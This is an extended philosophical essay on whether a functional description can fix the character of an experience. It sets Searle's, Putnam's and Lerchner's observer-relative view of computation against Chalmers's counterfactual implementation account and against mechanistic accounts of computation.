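# Can a functional description fix what an experience is like, or does representation always need an interpreter?

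## What it would mean for a functional description to fix an experience

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. On this view, a pain is a pain because injury causes it and because it causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Its physical make-up is not part of the definition. Much of the resistance to functionalism starts from the observation that a pain also hurts, and that a list of causes and effects, however long, might leave out that feeling.

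Philosophers call the hurt the phenomenal character of the pain. The phenomenal character, or quality, of an experience is what it is like to have it. Examples are the look of red, the timbre of a violin, and the green of the after-image left by a flash bulb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), philosophers generally agree that people can find these qualities by introspection and describe them in ordinary words such as "loud" and "sweet". An experience can have phenomenal character even when the person having it pays it no attention. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), the philosopher Ned Block imagines two people in pain, only one of whom is introspecting, and counts both pains as conscious because both hurt.

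A functional description specifies a system's states by their causes, effects and relations to one another, without mentioning what the system is made of. For example, a cold room puts a thermostat into a state that switches the heating on, and either a strip of bent metal or a microchip can be in that state. The dispute is over whether such a description, of a brain or of anything else, could fix what an experience is like.

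### Defining a state by its role

Functionalism grew out of the failure of logical behaviourism, which tried to translate "Henry has a toothache" into a sentence about Henry's tendency to moan and rub his jaw. Janet Levin's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts critics' replies that a person with a strong enough motive can hide excruciating pain, and that a skilled actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any. What people do when in pain depends on what else they believe and want. Functionalists therefore included other mental states in the definition, and the early ones, especially Hilary Putnam, based their model on the machine tables of computing theory.

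Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, explains the idea with a two-state machine that announces whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. We can show a little more with a three-state machine. Suppose it has a pressure pad and a loudspeaker, and at each tick of a clock it behaves as follows.

| Present state | Pressure on the pad | No pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | beep, go to B | silence, stay in A |
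| B | beep, stay in B | hum, go to C |
| C | siren, go to B | silence, go to A |

The machine beeps under pressure in both state A and state B, so an engineer could not tell from the beep alone which state it was in. The difference shows when the pressure stops. In B, the machine then hums and moves for one tick to C, a state something like tenderness, in which fresh pressure sets off the siren.

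What is state B? Block's answer for his own machine carries over: there is nothing more to the state than its place in the table. In brief, there is a state caused by pressure that causes a hum when the pressure stops, and to be in B is to be in that state. The full definition puts variables in place of the letters:

x is in B if and only if ∃P ∃Q ∃R [T(P, Q, R) and x is in Q]

"∃P" means "there is a state P", and T(P, Q, R) joins all six entries of the table into one sentence, with the variables P, Q and R replacing the names A, B and C. Relabeling the states 1, 2 and 3, or writing "pain" over the second row, does not change the machine. Each row has its own pair of sounds, so only one of the machine's states can be Q.

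The philosopher David Lewis extended the method to minds, using a technique of Frank Ramsey's. He starts with a theory, which might include the claims that injury tends to cause pain and that pain tends to cause anxiety, wincing and the belief that something is wrong with the body. He then replaces every mental term with a variable, which leaves a "Ramsey sentence" containing only words for stimulation, behaviour and causal relations. To be in pain is to be in the state that occupies pain's position in that sentence. This avoids a limitation of machine tables, whose rows stand for states of the whole machine, whereas a person can be in pain, anxious and convinced that it is raining at once. In both versions, as Block points out, the structure is connected to the world only at its inputs and outputs.

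A physical system implements such a table by carrying it out. Gears can implement the three-state table, and so can transistors. Being in B is a second-order property because it consists in having some other property, mechanical or electronic, with the right causes and effects. Block compares it to the property that sleeping pills share of having some ingredient that causes sleep, such as a barbiturate.

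The match between table and system has to cover more than what actually happens. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, then pairs the bucket's two successive physical conditions with the two states of Block's machine. The pairing fits what happened, but on Block's account it fails as an implementation because the table also specifies what would have happened with a different input, and the pairing does not guarantee that the water would have matched it. Facts about what would happen with inputs and states that do not occur make up a system's counterfactual structure.

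Functionalists also differ over how much detail the description should include. Some draw the roles from common sense, others from experimental psychology, and the finer the detail, the fewer creatures share a state. Block and Jerry Fodor gave the example of two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If every difference in response counts, the two have functionally different pains, so their desires to avoid pain also differ, and so do almost all their other mental states. Saying that two creatures have "the same functional organisation" therefore means little unless we specify how detailed the comparison is.

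### Two senses of "fix"

To fix an experience can mean to determine what it is like, so that any system satisfying the description must have an experience with the same quality. It can also mean to let a reader know what the experience is like. A description could do the first without the second, just as map coordinates determine a spot on the Earth's surface without showing the view from it. For example, a functional description might determine that a system has an experience with exactly the look of red, while a reader who has never seen colours learns nothing from it about that look.

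Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, the best known in this area, depends on this difference. Mary is a neuroscientist of the distant future who grows up in a black-and-white room and knows everything physical and functional about colour vision. When she walks out and sees red for the first time, she learns what it is like. Jackson concluded that the physical and functional facts are not all the facts. Block thinks this doesn't follow, because a person can have two concepts of one thing. I can think of the cramp in my leg as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction, or I can attend to how it feels and think of it as *this*, but there is only one cramp. On his account, Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew.

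Block admits that any account of these concepts is controversial. If his reply works, it shows that Mary's ignorance is compatible with her textbooks having determined the quality of seeing red, but it gives no reason to think that they did.

A phrase can also pick a thing out without determining its nature, and functionalists disagree about whether their definitions do more than that. Role functionalists, in Levin's terms, identify pain with the higher-level property of having some state that plays the pain role. Realiser functionalists identify it with whatever state plays the role, which in humans might be activity in certain nerve fibres. Block compares "pain", on this second view, to "the winning number", which can pick out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. If what pain feels like depends on the state that plays the role, and not on the role itself, then two creatures could satisfy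 the same functional description and feel different things.

### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Both sides of the debate use the word "intrinsic", but not always in the same sense. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, John Searle (1995) calls a feature intrinsic, or observer-independent, if it does not depend on the attitudes of observers or users. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it. Being a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature, because the object is a screwdriver only because people made it to be one, use it as one or regard it as one. For Searle, intrinsic features do not depend on minds, except for mental states themselves. A pain exists only because someone feels it, but it hurts whether or not anyone else interprets that person as being in pain.

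Block writes that phenomenal properties seem intrinsic, meaning that a state seems to have them regardless of its relations to anything else. He mentions lobotomy patients, who often say that their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. If pain were by definition a state that bothers people, these patients would be contradicting themselves, but Block, like many others, finds what they say perfectly intelligible. The example offers only limited support, because it relies on the patients' comparison with a remembered pain and because it removes one of pain's usual effects but leaves others, including the patients' reports that they are in pain.

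A heart's pumping shows why the two senses should be separated. Pumping is relational, because a heart pumps only in relation to the blood it moves. But hearts pumped blood for millions of years before anyone had a theory of circulation. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, uses the pumping of hearts as an example of a fact that holds whatever anyone calls it. So a property can be both relational and observer-independent. (It can't be observer-dependent without being relational, because depending on an observer is itself a relation.) It is therefore a mistake to argue that functional roles must depend on an observer because they are relational, or that the hurt of pain must be non-relational because it is there whether or not anyone interprets the sufferer. Ronald Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle shifts between several meanings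 of "intrinsic", which is a good reason to replace the word wherever an argument depends on it.

The word "function" can mean either a purpose or a causal role. Searle accepts that the heart pumps independently of observers, but he argues that pumping is its purpose only because of what people value. If they valued thumping noises above everything else, he says, the heart's function would be to thump. Larry Wright had proposed, without appealing to values, that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Searle objects that colds would then have the function of spreading cold germs. The roles in a machine table are causes and effects, not purposes, so a functionalist of the kind described above does not have to refute Searle here.

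### Representation, and three questions

When someone writes the word "red" on paper, the ink is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents, and the colour is the content, what the vehicle represents. Morse code, signal flags or the French word "rouge" could carry the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses examples like these to point out that representing red is not enough for anything to look red to anybody.

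A written word has its content only because people use it as they do, and philosophers call this kind of representation derived. Original representation has content that does not come from another interpreter. The usual candidate is a person's thought, such as the thought that a tomato is ripe. Searle, who holds that minds have such content, also calls it intrinsic. The numbers on a thermostat's dial are derived representations, but the metal strip inside bends as the room warms whether or not anyone is looking, and philosophers disagree about whether the bend represents the temperature. Some also take pain to represent damage to the body, while others doubt that it represents anything.

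With these terms in hand, three questions come apart that the debate tends to run together:

- Are functional roles there without an observer?
- If they are, do they determine the quality of an experience?
- Does representation need an interpreter?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A philosopher can hold that a brain's functional organisation is as real as the pumping of a heart and still deny that it determines how anything feels. It is also possible to hold that contents need an observer but causal roles do not. Searle made a similar distinction in The New York Review of Books between his older argument, that formal symbols do not by themselves have meanings, and his later one, that physics does not by itself make anything a symbol.

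The question about interpreters raises what we can call the dictionary problem. A system's states carry content only given a table that pairs them with contents, as a dictionary pairs words with meanings. But a table inside the system would consist of more states, which would need a table of their own.

There are four positions on these questions. Searle and Lerchner (2026) hold that computation exists only for an observer. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner calls this observer the "mapmaker", an experiencing agent that must sort physical states into symbols before there can be any computation. David Chalmers holds that functional organisation exists without an observer, and that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same kind of experience, a principle he calls organisational invariance. Others hold that experience depends on a system's physical makeup, so two systems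 could share an organisation and differ in what, if anything, they feel. Deflationists, as Block calls them, hold that an analysis of consciousness in terms of function, thought or representation leaves no further quality to describe.

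## The case that computation exists only for an observer

Searle and Lerchner both argue from a contrast between pain and computation. A pain hurts whether or not anyone interprets the sufferer. If a physical system computes only because someone interprets it as computing, then running the right computation can't be what makes the system feel pain. The inference is sound if computation does depend on an interpreter, but that premise is disputed. Searle defends it by asking what makes something a symbol, and Lerchner by asking where the ideas that symbols stand for come from. Lerchner also cites Putnam's 1988 argument that an ordinary object can count as running almost any program. Searle makes a similar claim about a wall.

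### Searle's argument about syntax

Searle's better-known argument is the Chinese room, from 1980. He imagines carrying out a program for understanding Chinese by handling the characters according to their shapes, without understanding a word of the language. He concludes that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, does not by itself give the symbols meaning. Here he took for granted that there are symbols in the room. In his 1990 address, he calls this a mistake that he should have seen ten years earlier. His new point is that physics does not make anything a symbol.

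Either of the two arguments could succeed even if the other fails. A critic might answer the Chinese room by explaining how symbols get their meanings, perhaps through causal links with the things they stand for, but would still have to explain what makes a physical state a symbol. Another critic might insist that a circuit really does handle 0s and 1s, yet agree with Searle that it understands nothing.

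The 1990 argument has four main steps:

1. The textbook definition of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, is in terms of manipulating symbols such as 0 and 1.
2. Physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol", although every particular symbol is a physical thing.
3. People therefore assign computation to physical systems and do not discover it in them.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is in itself a digital computer, although anyone could interpret it as one.

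In support of the second step, Searle points to the variety of things philosophers accept as computers. Block describes logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls a gate open. Zenon Pylyshyn proposes pigeons that peck in the pattern of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. Functionalists like these cases because they suggest that the material doesn't matter. Searle replies that carburettors can also be made of brass or steel, but nobody thinks you can make one out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. He argues that a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

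By that standard everything is a computer. Searle says that some pattern of molecules in the wall behind him matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. He thinks a tighter definition, which required a program's states to cause one another, could probably exclude the wall. His deeper claim doesn't depend on the wall. It is that a physical system computes only under someone's interpretation, however good that interpretation is. For example, we might find rocks shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if someone used them or regarded them that way. Similarly, he allows that a neuroscientist might find a pattern in the brain that matches a text-editing program, but denies that this would make the brain run the program.

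Searle also denies that programs explain anything by themselves. We say that a key deletes a line because the machine is running one text editor and not another. He compares this to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Both explanations work, he thinks, because we know that someone wrote the book or the program with certain intentions. Without the programmer, there is only the hardware, and its physical causes produce everything the machine does. This part of the argument is weaker, because Searle counts pumping as a fact about the heart even though pumping has no causal powers beyond those of the heart's muscle and valves.

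Someone who thinks the brain is a computer might look for its user inside the brain. Searle thinks cognitive scientists often do this without noticing. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, ends with a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asks who reads it. Daniel Dennett's answer is to divide the reader into simpler and simpler readers. A machine multiplies six by eight by adding repeatedly, adds by operating on binary digits, and operates on those digits by flipping switches, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to count the switches' positions as 0 and 1.

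He makes one exception, for a person who does long division by consciously following the rules. That person is computing whether or not anyone else is watching. His view therefore requires a mind for every computation, but not always a second person.

### Putnam's mapping

Two years before Searle described his wall, Putnam published a general construction for matching physical objects to programs, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* that he was attacking a theory he had done more than any other philosopher to establish. In a small version of the construction, a rock passes through six different physical states in six seconds, and an automaton alternates between two states, A and B.

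| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B |

If A is defined as "s1 or s3 or s5" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABAB, so it counts as running the automaton. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label six distinct states with two letters, one for each possible six-letter string. If A is instead "s1 or s2 or s5" and B is "s3 or s4 or s6", the same rock runs AABBAB.

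The construction assumes, among other things, that the six states are distinct. If the rock had returned to s1 in the third second, it could not have run AABBAB, because s1 would have had to be both A and B. This is a mild condition for a rock, whose molecules are unlikely ever to return to exactly the same arrangement.

The argument also assumes that any physical states, however little they have in common, can be joined with "or" and treated as one state. And it assumes that matching what actually happened is enough, which Block denied in the case of the bucket of water. If a warm hand had put the rock into a seventh state, the definitions would have given that state no label, and defenders of observer-independent organisation start from this gap.

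Finally, the automaton in the example has no inputs or outputs. A rock could not run the machine from the previous section, because it has no pressure pad or loudspeaker. But if a system does have the right inputs and outputs, Putnam's method assigns it whatever inner states the description requires. He concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviourism". The skilled actor who only pretends to be in pain would have the inner states that define pain, although functionalists included inner states partly to exclude him.

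The philosopher Jack Copeland replied that in cases like the wall, the computation comes entirely from the labelling. He treats a computer as a pair ⟨e, L⟩, where e is an object and L is a labelling of its states. To make a wall run WordStar, someone would have to record the wall's whole history, record a run of WordStar, and then write a labelling that matches the two moment by moment. That labelling would be useless for the next run, and any other object could replace the wall. Copeland accepts only "honest" labellings, which stay the same over time and leave the object itself to do the computing.

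Spencer, Roesch and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Platforms of Computation*, accept this requirement and still conclude that computation needs an observer. They say computing requires a system with its own dynamics, a way to constrain those dynamics, and a fixed mapping from the system's states to meanings. A sundial meets all three conditions. The sun moves the shadow, the position of the pointer and dial constrains the shadow's movement, and the marks on the dial map the shadow's position to the time. A wall could not run a word processor by this standard. But a circuit that holds five volts stores a 1 only under a mapping, and they argue that an observer has to supply the mapping because it is not in the circuit's physics.

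Spencer and colleagues concede, however, that the observer could be another machine, or another layer of the same machine. Inside a computer, one circuit "observes" another only by responding differently to five volts and to zero. If that response is enough, computation is relational but observer-independent, like the pumping of a heart. Searle and Lerchner's conclusion requires an observer with a mind, which Spencer and colleagues do not argue for.

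### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner does argue for it. He starts from the standard account of implementation, in which a function f maps the physical states of a machine to the states of an abstract computation. Suppose that physical laws take the machine from state p to state p′, and that the rules of the computation lead from A to A′. The machine implements this step of the computation if

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

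In an adding machine, for instance, f could map a pattern of voltages p to "2 + 3" and another pattern p′ to "5". Letting the machine run and then translating the result with f has to give the same answer as translating p first and then doing the sum.

Lerchner then argues that A is a concept, and that an agent forms a concept such as red by having many experiences of red and extracting what they share. A clustering algorithm can also find what data points share, but in his view it finds only a location in a space of numbers, because no experience of red ties the points together. If A exists only in the mind of an agent with experiences, then the link between the voltages and A must also be in the mind of such an agent, the mapmaker.

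A natural objection is that circuits sort voltages into high and low without anybody's help. Lerchner agrees that they do something like this, which he calls discretisation. A transistor settles at a stable level, such as five volts, and stays there despite small disturbances. He distinguishes this from alphabetisation, which means assigning stable levels to a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol, nothing has happened in the computation. He infers that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

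Lerchner illustrates the point with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Decoded with one key, the sequence is a melody; with another, the same melody played backwards; and with a third, a stream of stock-market prices. Dividing the voltages into coarser or finer symbols might turn it into noise. He argues that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings, so a mapmaker has to choose one before there is any particular computation.

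His last step concerns the order of explanation. He says that functionalists start with physics, derive computation from it, and then derive consciousness from computation. He proposes a different order:

physics → consciousness → concepts → computation

Lerchner argues that certain physical processes give rise to experience, and that agents with experiences form concepts, assign arbitrary physical tokens to them, and write rules for handling the tokens. Anyone who explains consciousness by computation is therefore trying to explain conscious agents by something that only conscious agents can produce. He says an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution.

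### Does a choice of mappings mean that none is privileged?

Bishop and Nasuto, who defend Lerchner, give a simpler example than the melody. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with 5 V as "true" | Reading with 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false: false | true, true: true |
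| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true: true | false, false: false |

A logic gate that computes "and" when 5 volts means "true" computes "or" when 0 volts means "true". Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what the gate computes depends on how the observer maps voltages to truth values.

The function a gate computes depends on the mapping from voltages to "true" and "false", but only within limits. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one input is true, and so in two of the four rows of its truth table. A gate whose output is the same in three rows and different in one keeps that split under every mapping, even one that varies from wire to wire, so nobody can read it as computing "exclusive or". Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that fewer functions fit a circuit as it becomes more complex,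 but they maintain that some dependence on the mapping always remains.

Similar limits apply to Lerchner's melody. Suppose the tune is C, C, G, and the device produces 2 volts, 2 volts and 3 volts. Played backwards, the tune is G, C, C, so the key for the backward reading would have to turn 2 volts into G at the first step and C at the second, which no fixed key can do. The backward reading works only if the voltages never repeat, they repeat in a suitably symmetrical pattern, or the key changes while the device runs. Copeland's requirement of honesty excludes the last option. With a fixed key, the stock prices would also have to repeat wherever the voltages do.

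The example does show that the voltages do not determine what they represent. Bishop has made the same point with a chess program that someone connects to coloured lights, which change with the pieces on the board. He and Nasuto say that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. The electronics certainly do not determine whether it is playing chess or making art. But in both cases the machine goes through the same states for the same physical reasons, and a functionalist can say that this is all a functional description was meant to capture. The definition of state B in the previous section used variables in place of names, so renaming the states made no difference to it.

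Changing how coarsely we divide the voltages matters more, because it can change the pattern itself. Here too, the fact that the states can be grouped in many ways does not entail that no grouping is better than another. The argument also needs the premise that nothing in the world favours any of them.

That premise is not obvious, and thermodynamics is one of several counterexamples that the computer scientist Graham White brings against Searle in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*. There are countless ways to group the arrangements of molecules in a gas. Grouping them by pressure, temperature and volume gives us laws that predict what the gas will do, which an arbitrary grouping would not. We choose these variables, but we don't choose whether the laws hold. White quotes a joke by Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore that if entropy only measured somebody's ignorance,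 an ice cube would melt when I became sufficiently ignorant of it.

Putnam's grouping does badly on this test. "s1 or s3 or s5" only labels three moments in the rock's history, so someone who doesn't already know that history can learn that the rock is in A and still have no reason to expect B next. The 64 labellings are therefore no evidence that a brain's organisation is equally arbitrary.

It is harder to show that exactly one grouping is best. Bishop and Nasuto argue that evolutionary history and neuroscience narrow the choice of computational descriptions but don't reduce it to one. If they are right, and a brain has several equally good descriptions, then a functionalist has to say which of them determines the person's experience, or explain how all of them could. That is a real difficulty for functionalism, but it doesn't show that the descriptions depend on an observer.

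### Does a process depend on the people who have a concept of it?

Searle's third step, that people assign computation and do not discover it, is supposed to follow from the second, that physics does not define symbols. Endicott, whom White quotes, complained that Searle's work gives "intrinsic" three meanings. It can describe a property that lower-level properties determine, one that we can define in a particular vocabulary, or one that is real and not merely "as if". The second step is about definition and the third is about reality, so Searle would need to show that whatever physics does not define is not real. That claim would be too strong, since physics doesn't define "heart" or "photosynthesis" and he accepts both as real. Endicott concluded that Searle had "failed to generate any convincing argument against cognitivism", which is Searle's name for the view that the brain is a digital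 computer.

White offers an explanation of why it is tempting to conclude that computation needs an observer. We can pick out the same wall by the molecules that match WordStar or by a different set of molecules. Only the first description implies that the wall implements WordStar. What we can infer therefore depends on how we describe the wall, not only on which wall it is. White finds the same feature in Aristotle's remark that a doctor who builds a house does so as a housebuilder, not as a doctor. We need the concept of a housebuilder to explain how the house got built, but the house does not need an observer to exist.

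His biological example is closer to computing. DNA codes for amino acids in groups of three bases, and nothing about a triplet requires it to stand for a particular amino acid. The scheme is partly a historical accident that became established because a standard code is useful. Biologists need the concepts of a code and a triplet to describe this process, but cells were making proteins long before biologists existed.

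Searle could reply that DNA is just more chemistry, which biologists choose to describe in the language of codes. White's examples don't rule that out, so they don't prove that computation is observer-independent. They do show that we can't infer that computation is observer-relative merely because describing it takes a special vocabulary. Searle's stronger argument is that a carburettor is defined by its physical effects and a computer is not. A functionalist will answer that the rows of a machine table are also defined by causes and effects. Searle rejects this answer because he holds that a state has a computational role only if someone assigns it one. But that is the point in dispute, since nobody has to assign the role if it consists of the state's causes and effects.

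Lerchner's revised order of explanation has a similar problem. People formed the concept of digestion by reflecting on their experience, so we could write "physics → consciousness → concepts → digestion". That is a reasonable history of the concept, but it is false as a history of digestion itself. Lerchner can reply that digestion is a physical process, whereas computation, as he defines it, is the handling of tokens that someone has paired with concepts. On that definition, computation does need a mapmaker. But a functionalist could accept the definition and say that experience depends instead on the causal organisation that exists before anyone pairs it with anything.

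The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already proposed defining computation without representation, using "digits" that a mechanism's own organisation distinguishes. Lerchner answers that a mechanism may have stable states, but someone outside it must still group them into an alphabet. Kanai takes the opposing view in a 2026 response that Bishop and Nasuto discuss: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." He proposes that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal organisation, not on the labels people give its states.

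Bishop and Nasuto reply to Kanai that "the right organisation" is a type, which many systems could share, and that because types are abstract, a mapmaker still has to identify which systems belong to one. This confuses belonging to a type with being identified as belonging to it. Bishop and Nasuto themselves think that consciousness depends on self-maintaining metabolism, which many organisms share, and an organism is alive whether or not a biologist classifies it. They separately object that two systems could share a causal organisation but differ in the physical processes that matter for experience, which does not depend on observers.

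Lerchner anticipates the charge that his mapmaker is a little reader inside the head. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without anyone deciding how. Yet he also says that thermodynamics can produce stable states but never a finite alphabet. An organism is a physical system too, so if its metabolism can do the sorting, Lerchner needs to explain why a circuit's electronics could not. He answers that the organism has experiences and the circuit does not. But a functionalist thinks that having experiences is itself a matter of organisation, so Lerchner is assuming what he was supposed to prove. Bishop and Nasuto mention that another critic, Seraphina, has accused Lerchner of circularity. They reply that functionalists assume their own conclusion when they count a machine as conscious because it runs the right computation,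 though circularity on one side would not excuse it on the other.

Even a successful argument might not rule out a role for computation in consciousness. Chrisley, whose 2026 paper Bishop and Nasuto also discuss, points out that driving a McLaren is not sufficient for winning a Grand Prix, but that drivers do win in McLarens. Similarly, computation might be a necessary part of some larger set of conditions that together suffice for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would produce consciousness and that "computation" would only be a description of them. That reply will not persuade a reader who doubts that computation is only a description.

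## The case that functional organisation is there without an observer

Putnam's rock goes through the sequence ABABAB, but his construction doesn't specify what the rock would have done in other circumstances. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) bases his reply on this omission. He argues that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, and that very few systems implement the complicated automata that might matter to a mind.

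Chalmers lets Putnam group the rock's physical states however he likes and objects to the transitions between them. A critic could object instead to grouped states such as "s1 or s3 or s5", whose members seem to have nothing in common. But that objection would need an objective line between natural and unnatural states if having a mind is to be an objective matter, and Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw one.

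### What the system would have done

We can read a rule such as A → B in two ways. On the weak reading, B followed A every time the system happened to be in A. On the strong reading, the system would go to B if it were in A, however it got there. Chalmers requires the strong reading, and he requires it for every rule in the automaton's table, including rules that never come into play. If f maps physical states to states of the automaton, then:

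for every rule P → Q, if the system were in a state p with f(p) = P, this would cause it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q

The rock fails this test even for the transitions it made. If the sun had come out in the third second, the rock might have gone from s3 into a state that has no label. Chalmers points out that Putnam relied on facts about the rock's surroundings in the later seconds, as well as the rock's state and the laws of nature, to argue that what came next was determined. The rock also fails the test for rules the automaton never uses. Suppose the automaton has two further states, C and D, with the rules C → D and D → C, and never enters them. Putnam's method pairs no physical states with C and D, so nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from one to the other.

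Both failures are surprisingly easy to repair. A "clock" is any part of a system that reliably steps through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A "dial" is any part that stays in whatever position it starts in, like a scratch on a rock. We can then label the combined states of the clock and the dial as follows.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
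| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial stays at 1. The system reliably alternates between A and B and never enters C or D, but it would have alternated between C and D if the dial had been at 2. As long as the clock keeps entering new states, all four rules hold on the strong reading. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs, and he thinks most physical systems have both. So the demand for counterfactuals does not by itself defeat Putnam's argument.

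Chalmers attributes the problem to the automaton's lack of inputs. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the whole table amounts to a few chains of states that end in loops. What a person does next depends on what happens to them, and a wind-up toy that went through the same states as a person would not be thinking. Adding inputs to the automaton lets its states branch, and the clock and dial cannot implement that branching because they carry on in the same way whatever the input.

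But Putnam's method works again if the system keeps a record of its inputs. Suppose the three-state machine with the pressure pad starts in A. The record "pressure" can count as B, "pressure, no pressure" as C, and "pressure, no pressure, no pressure" as A again. Any device that makes the right sounds and keeps such a record then has all three states, whatever else is going on inside it. In an example from Chalmers, one automaton outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another first works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, a device that implements the first automaton also implements the second. By the same reasoning, any two people who would behave alike in every situation would have the same mental states, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera, which is very nearly the behaviourism that Putnam said would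 follow.

### States with many parts

A state of a finite-state automaton has no inner structure, whereas the states of brains and computers have parts. Chalmers therefore uses combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], one for each part. The rules determine each part's next value from the current values of the parts and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each part and a mapping from the physical states of each region to the values of that part.

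Suppose a system has ten parts with two possible values each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall states. If these states had no structure, someone using Putnam's method could assign any physical states to each of the 1,024 labels. With separate parts, they can label only the states of the ten regions, two for each region, and those twenty labels determine which overall state the system is in. Each of the 1,024 states must then lead to the right next value in each of the ten parts, which makes 10,240 requirements, or 20,480 with a single on/off input. Most of these requirements concern combinations that the system may never enter.

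Keeping records no longer helps, because each part's next value also depends on the other parts, and a record of the part's own past would usually lack that information. Each part would have to copy the records of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. Chalmers calculates that a system imitating a brain in this way would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

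He admits that such a system, if it could exist, would satisfy his definition, and he thinks it shouldn't. One remedy would be to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule instead of a patchwork, but he leaves the details to others. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since computers often move the same item of data from one part of memory to another. Without some such requirement, however, we could define "the value of part 1" by any grouping of overall states, and dividing the system into parts would add no constraint. He has not said exactly what makes parts independent, which leaves a real gap in the definition, but the rock and the wall still come nowhere near satisfying it.

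Chalmers can use the definition to answer Searle's deeper claim that even a good match between a system and a program is only someone's interpretation. The definition requires that a suitable mapping exist, whether or not anybody has made it. Similarly, whether a mountain range has a route that stays below 2,000 metres depends on the mountains, even if nobody has looked for one.

Schweizer (2011), in *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind*, argues that the counterfactuals required for implementation still depend on our purposes. A pocket calculator that accepts six digits cannot add 1,000,000 to itself, so it fails some of the counterfactuals for addition. He concludes that implementation is a matter of degree, and that how many counterfactuals are enough depends only on our interests. This is right about addition in general, which covers infinitely many sums. But the automata Chalmers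 has in mind are finite, and a working calculator implements a whole table for six-digit numbers. It would display the same result for 17 + 25 whether or not we chose to call it an adding machine.

The definition allows one system to implement many automata at once. A computer can run several programs, and everything implements the automaton that has only one state. For Chalmers, this makes computation observer-relative only in the weak sense that we choose which of the true descriptions to use. He accepts that a machine running two suitably complex programs might have two minds, so a mind would belong to a system together with one of its automata. He applies the same reasoning to the Chinese room, where Searle's brain implements one automaton and the slips of paper implement another. For Chalmers, the slips count because different marks on them would have led to different marks later, even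 though the causal route from one slip to the next runs through a person.

### Typing states by what a mechanism does with them

Piccinini explains computation in terms of mechanisms instead of mappings, because he thinks mappings make computation too easy to find. He identifies the parts of a computing mechanism by what they contribute to its working, as we identify a valve by what it does in a heart. The mechanism handles physical states according to a rule that depends only on differences between them, not on what they are made of. Two voltages belong to the same type of state, or "digit", if the mechanism treats them alike, as when a circuit responds in the same way to 4.8 and 5.1 volts. The mechanism therefore determines how voltages are grouped, although the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary. This makes Piccinini stricter than Chalmers, who accepts any grouping that gives the right transitions.

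Ma and Kanai (2026) develop this idea in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, in reply to Searle, Putnam and Lerchner. They distinguish interpreting a system from implementing a computation. An engineer interprets a voltage by calling it "1", but whether that voltage opens the next gate depends on the circuit. They argue that if consciousness is computational at all, it depends on the kind of organisation that determines whether the gate opens. They propose two criteria that such organisation must satisfy.

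**Criterion C1** requires that the organisation stay the same under any renaming of the system's states and variables that doesn't change its behaviour. Ma and Kanai compare this to a triangle, whose angles stay the same when we swap the x and y axes. Being the winning side of a coin fails the test, because it depends on what the bettors have agreed. Ma and Kanai call properties that pass C1 "intrinsic", by which they mean observer-independent. These properties can be thoroughly relational, since they include the effects of one part of a system on another.

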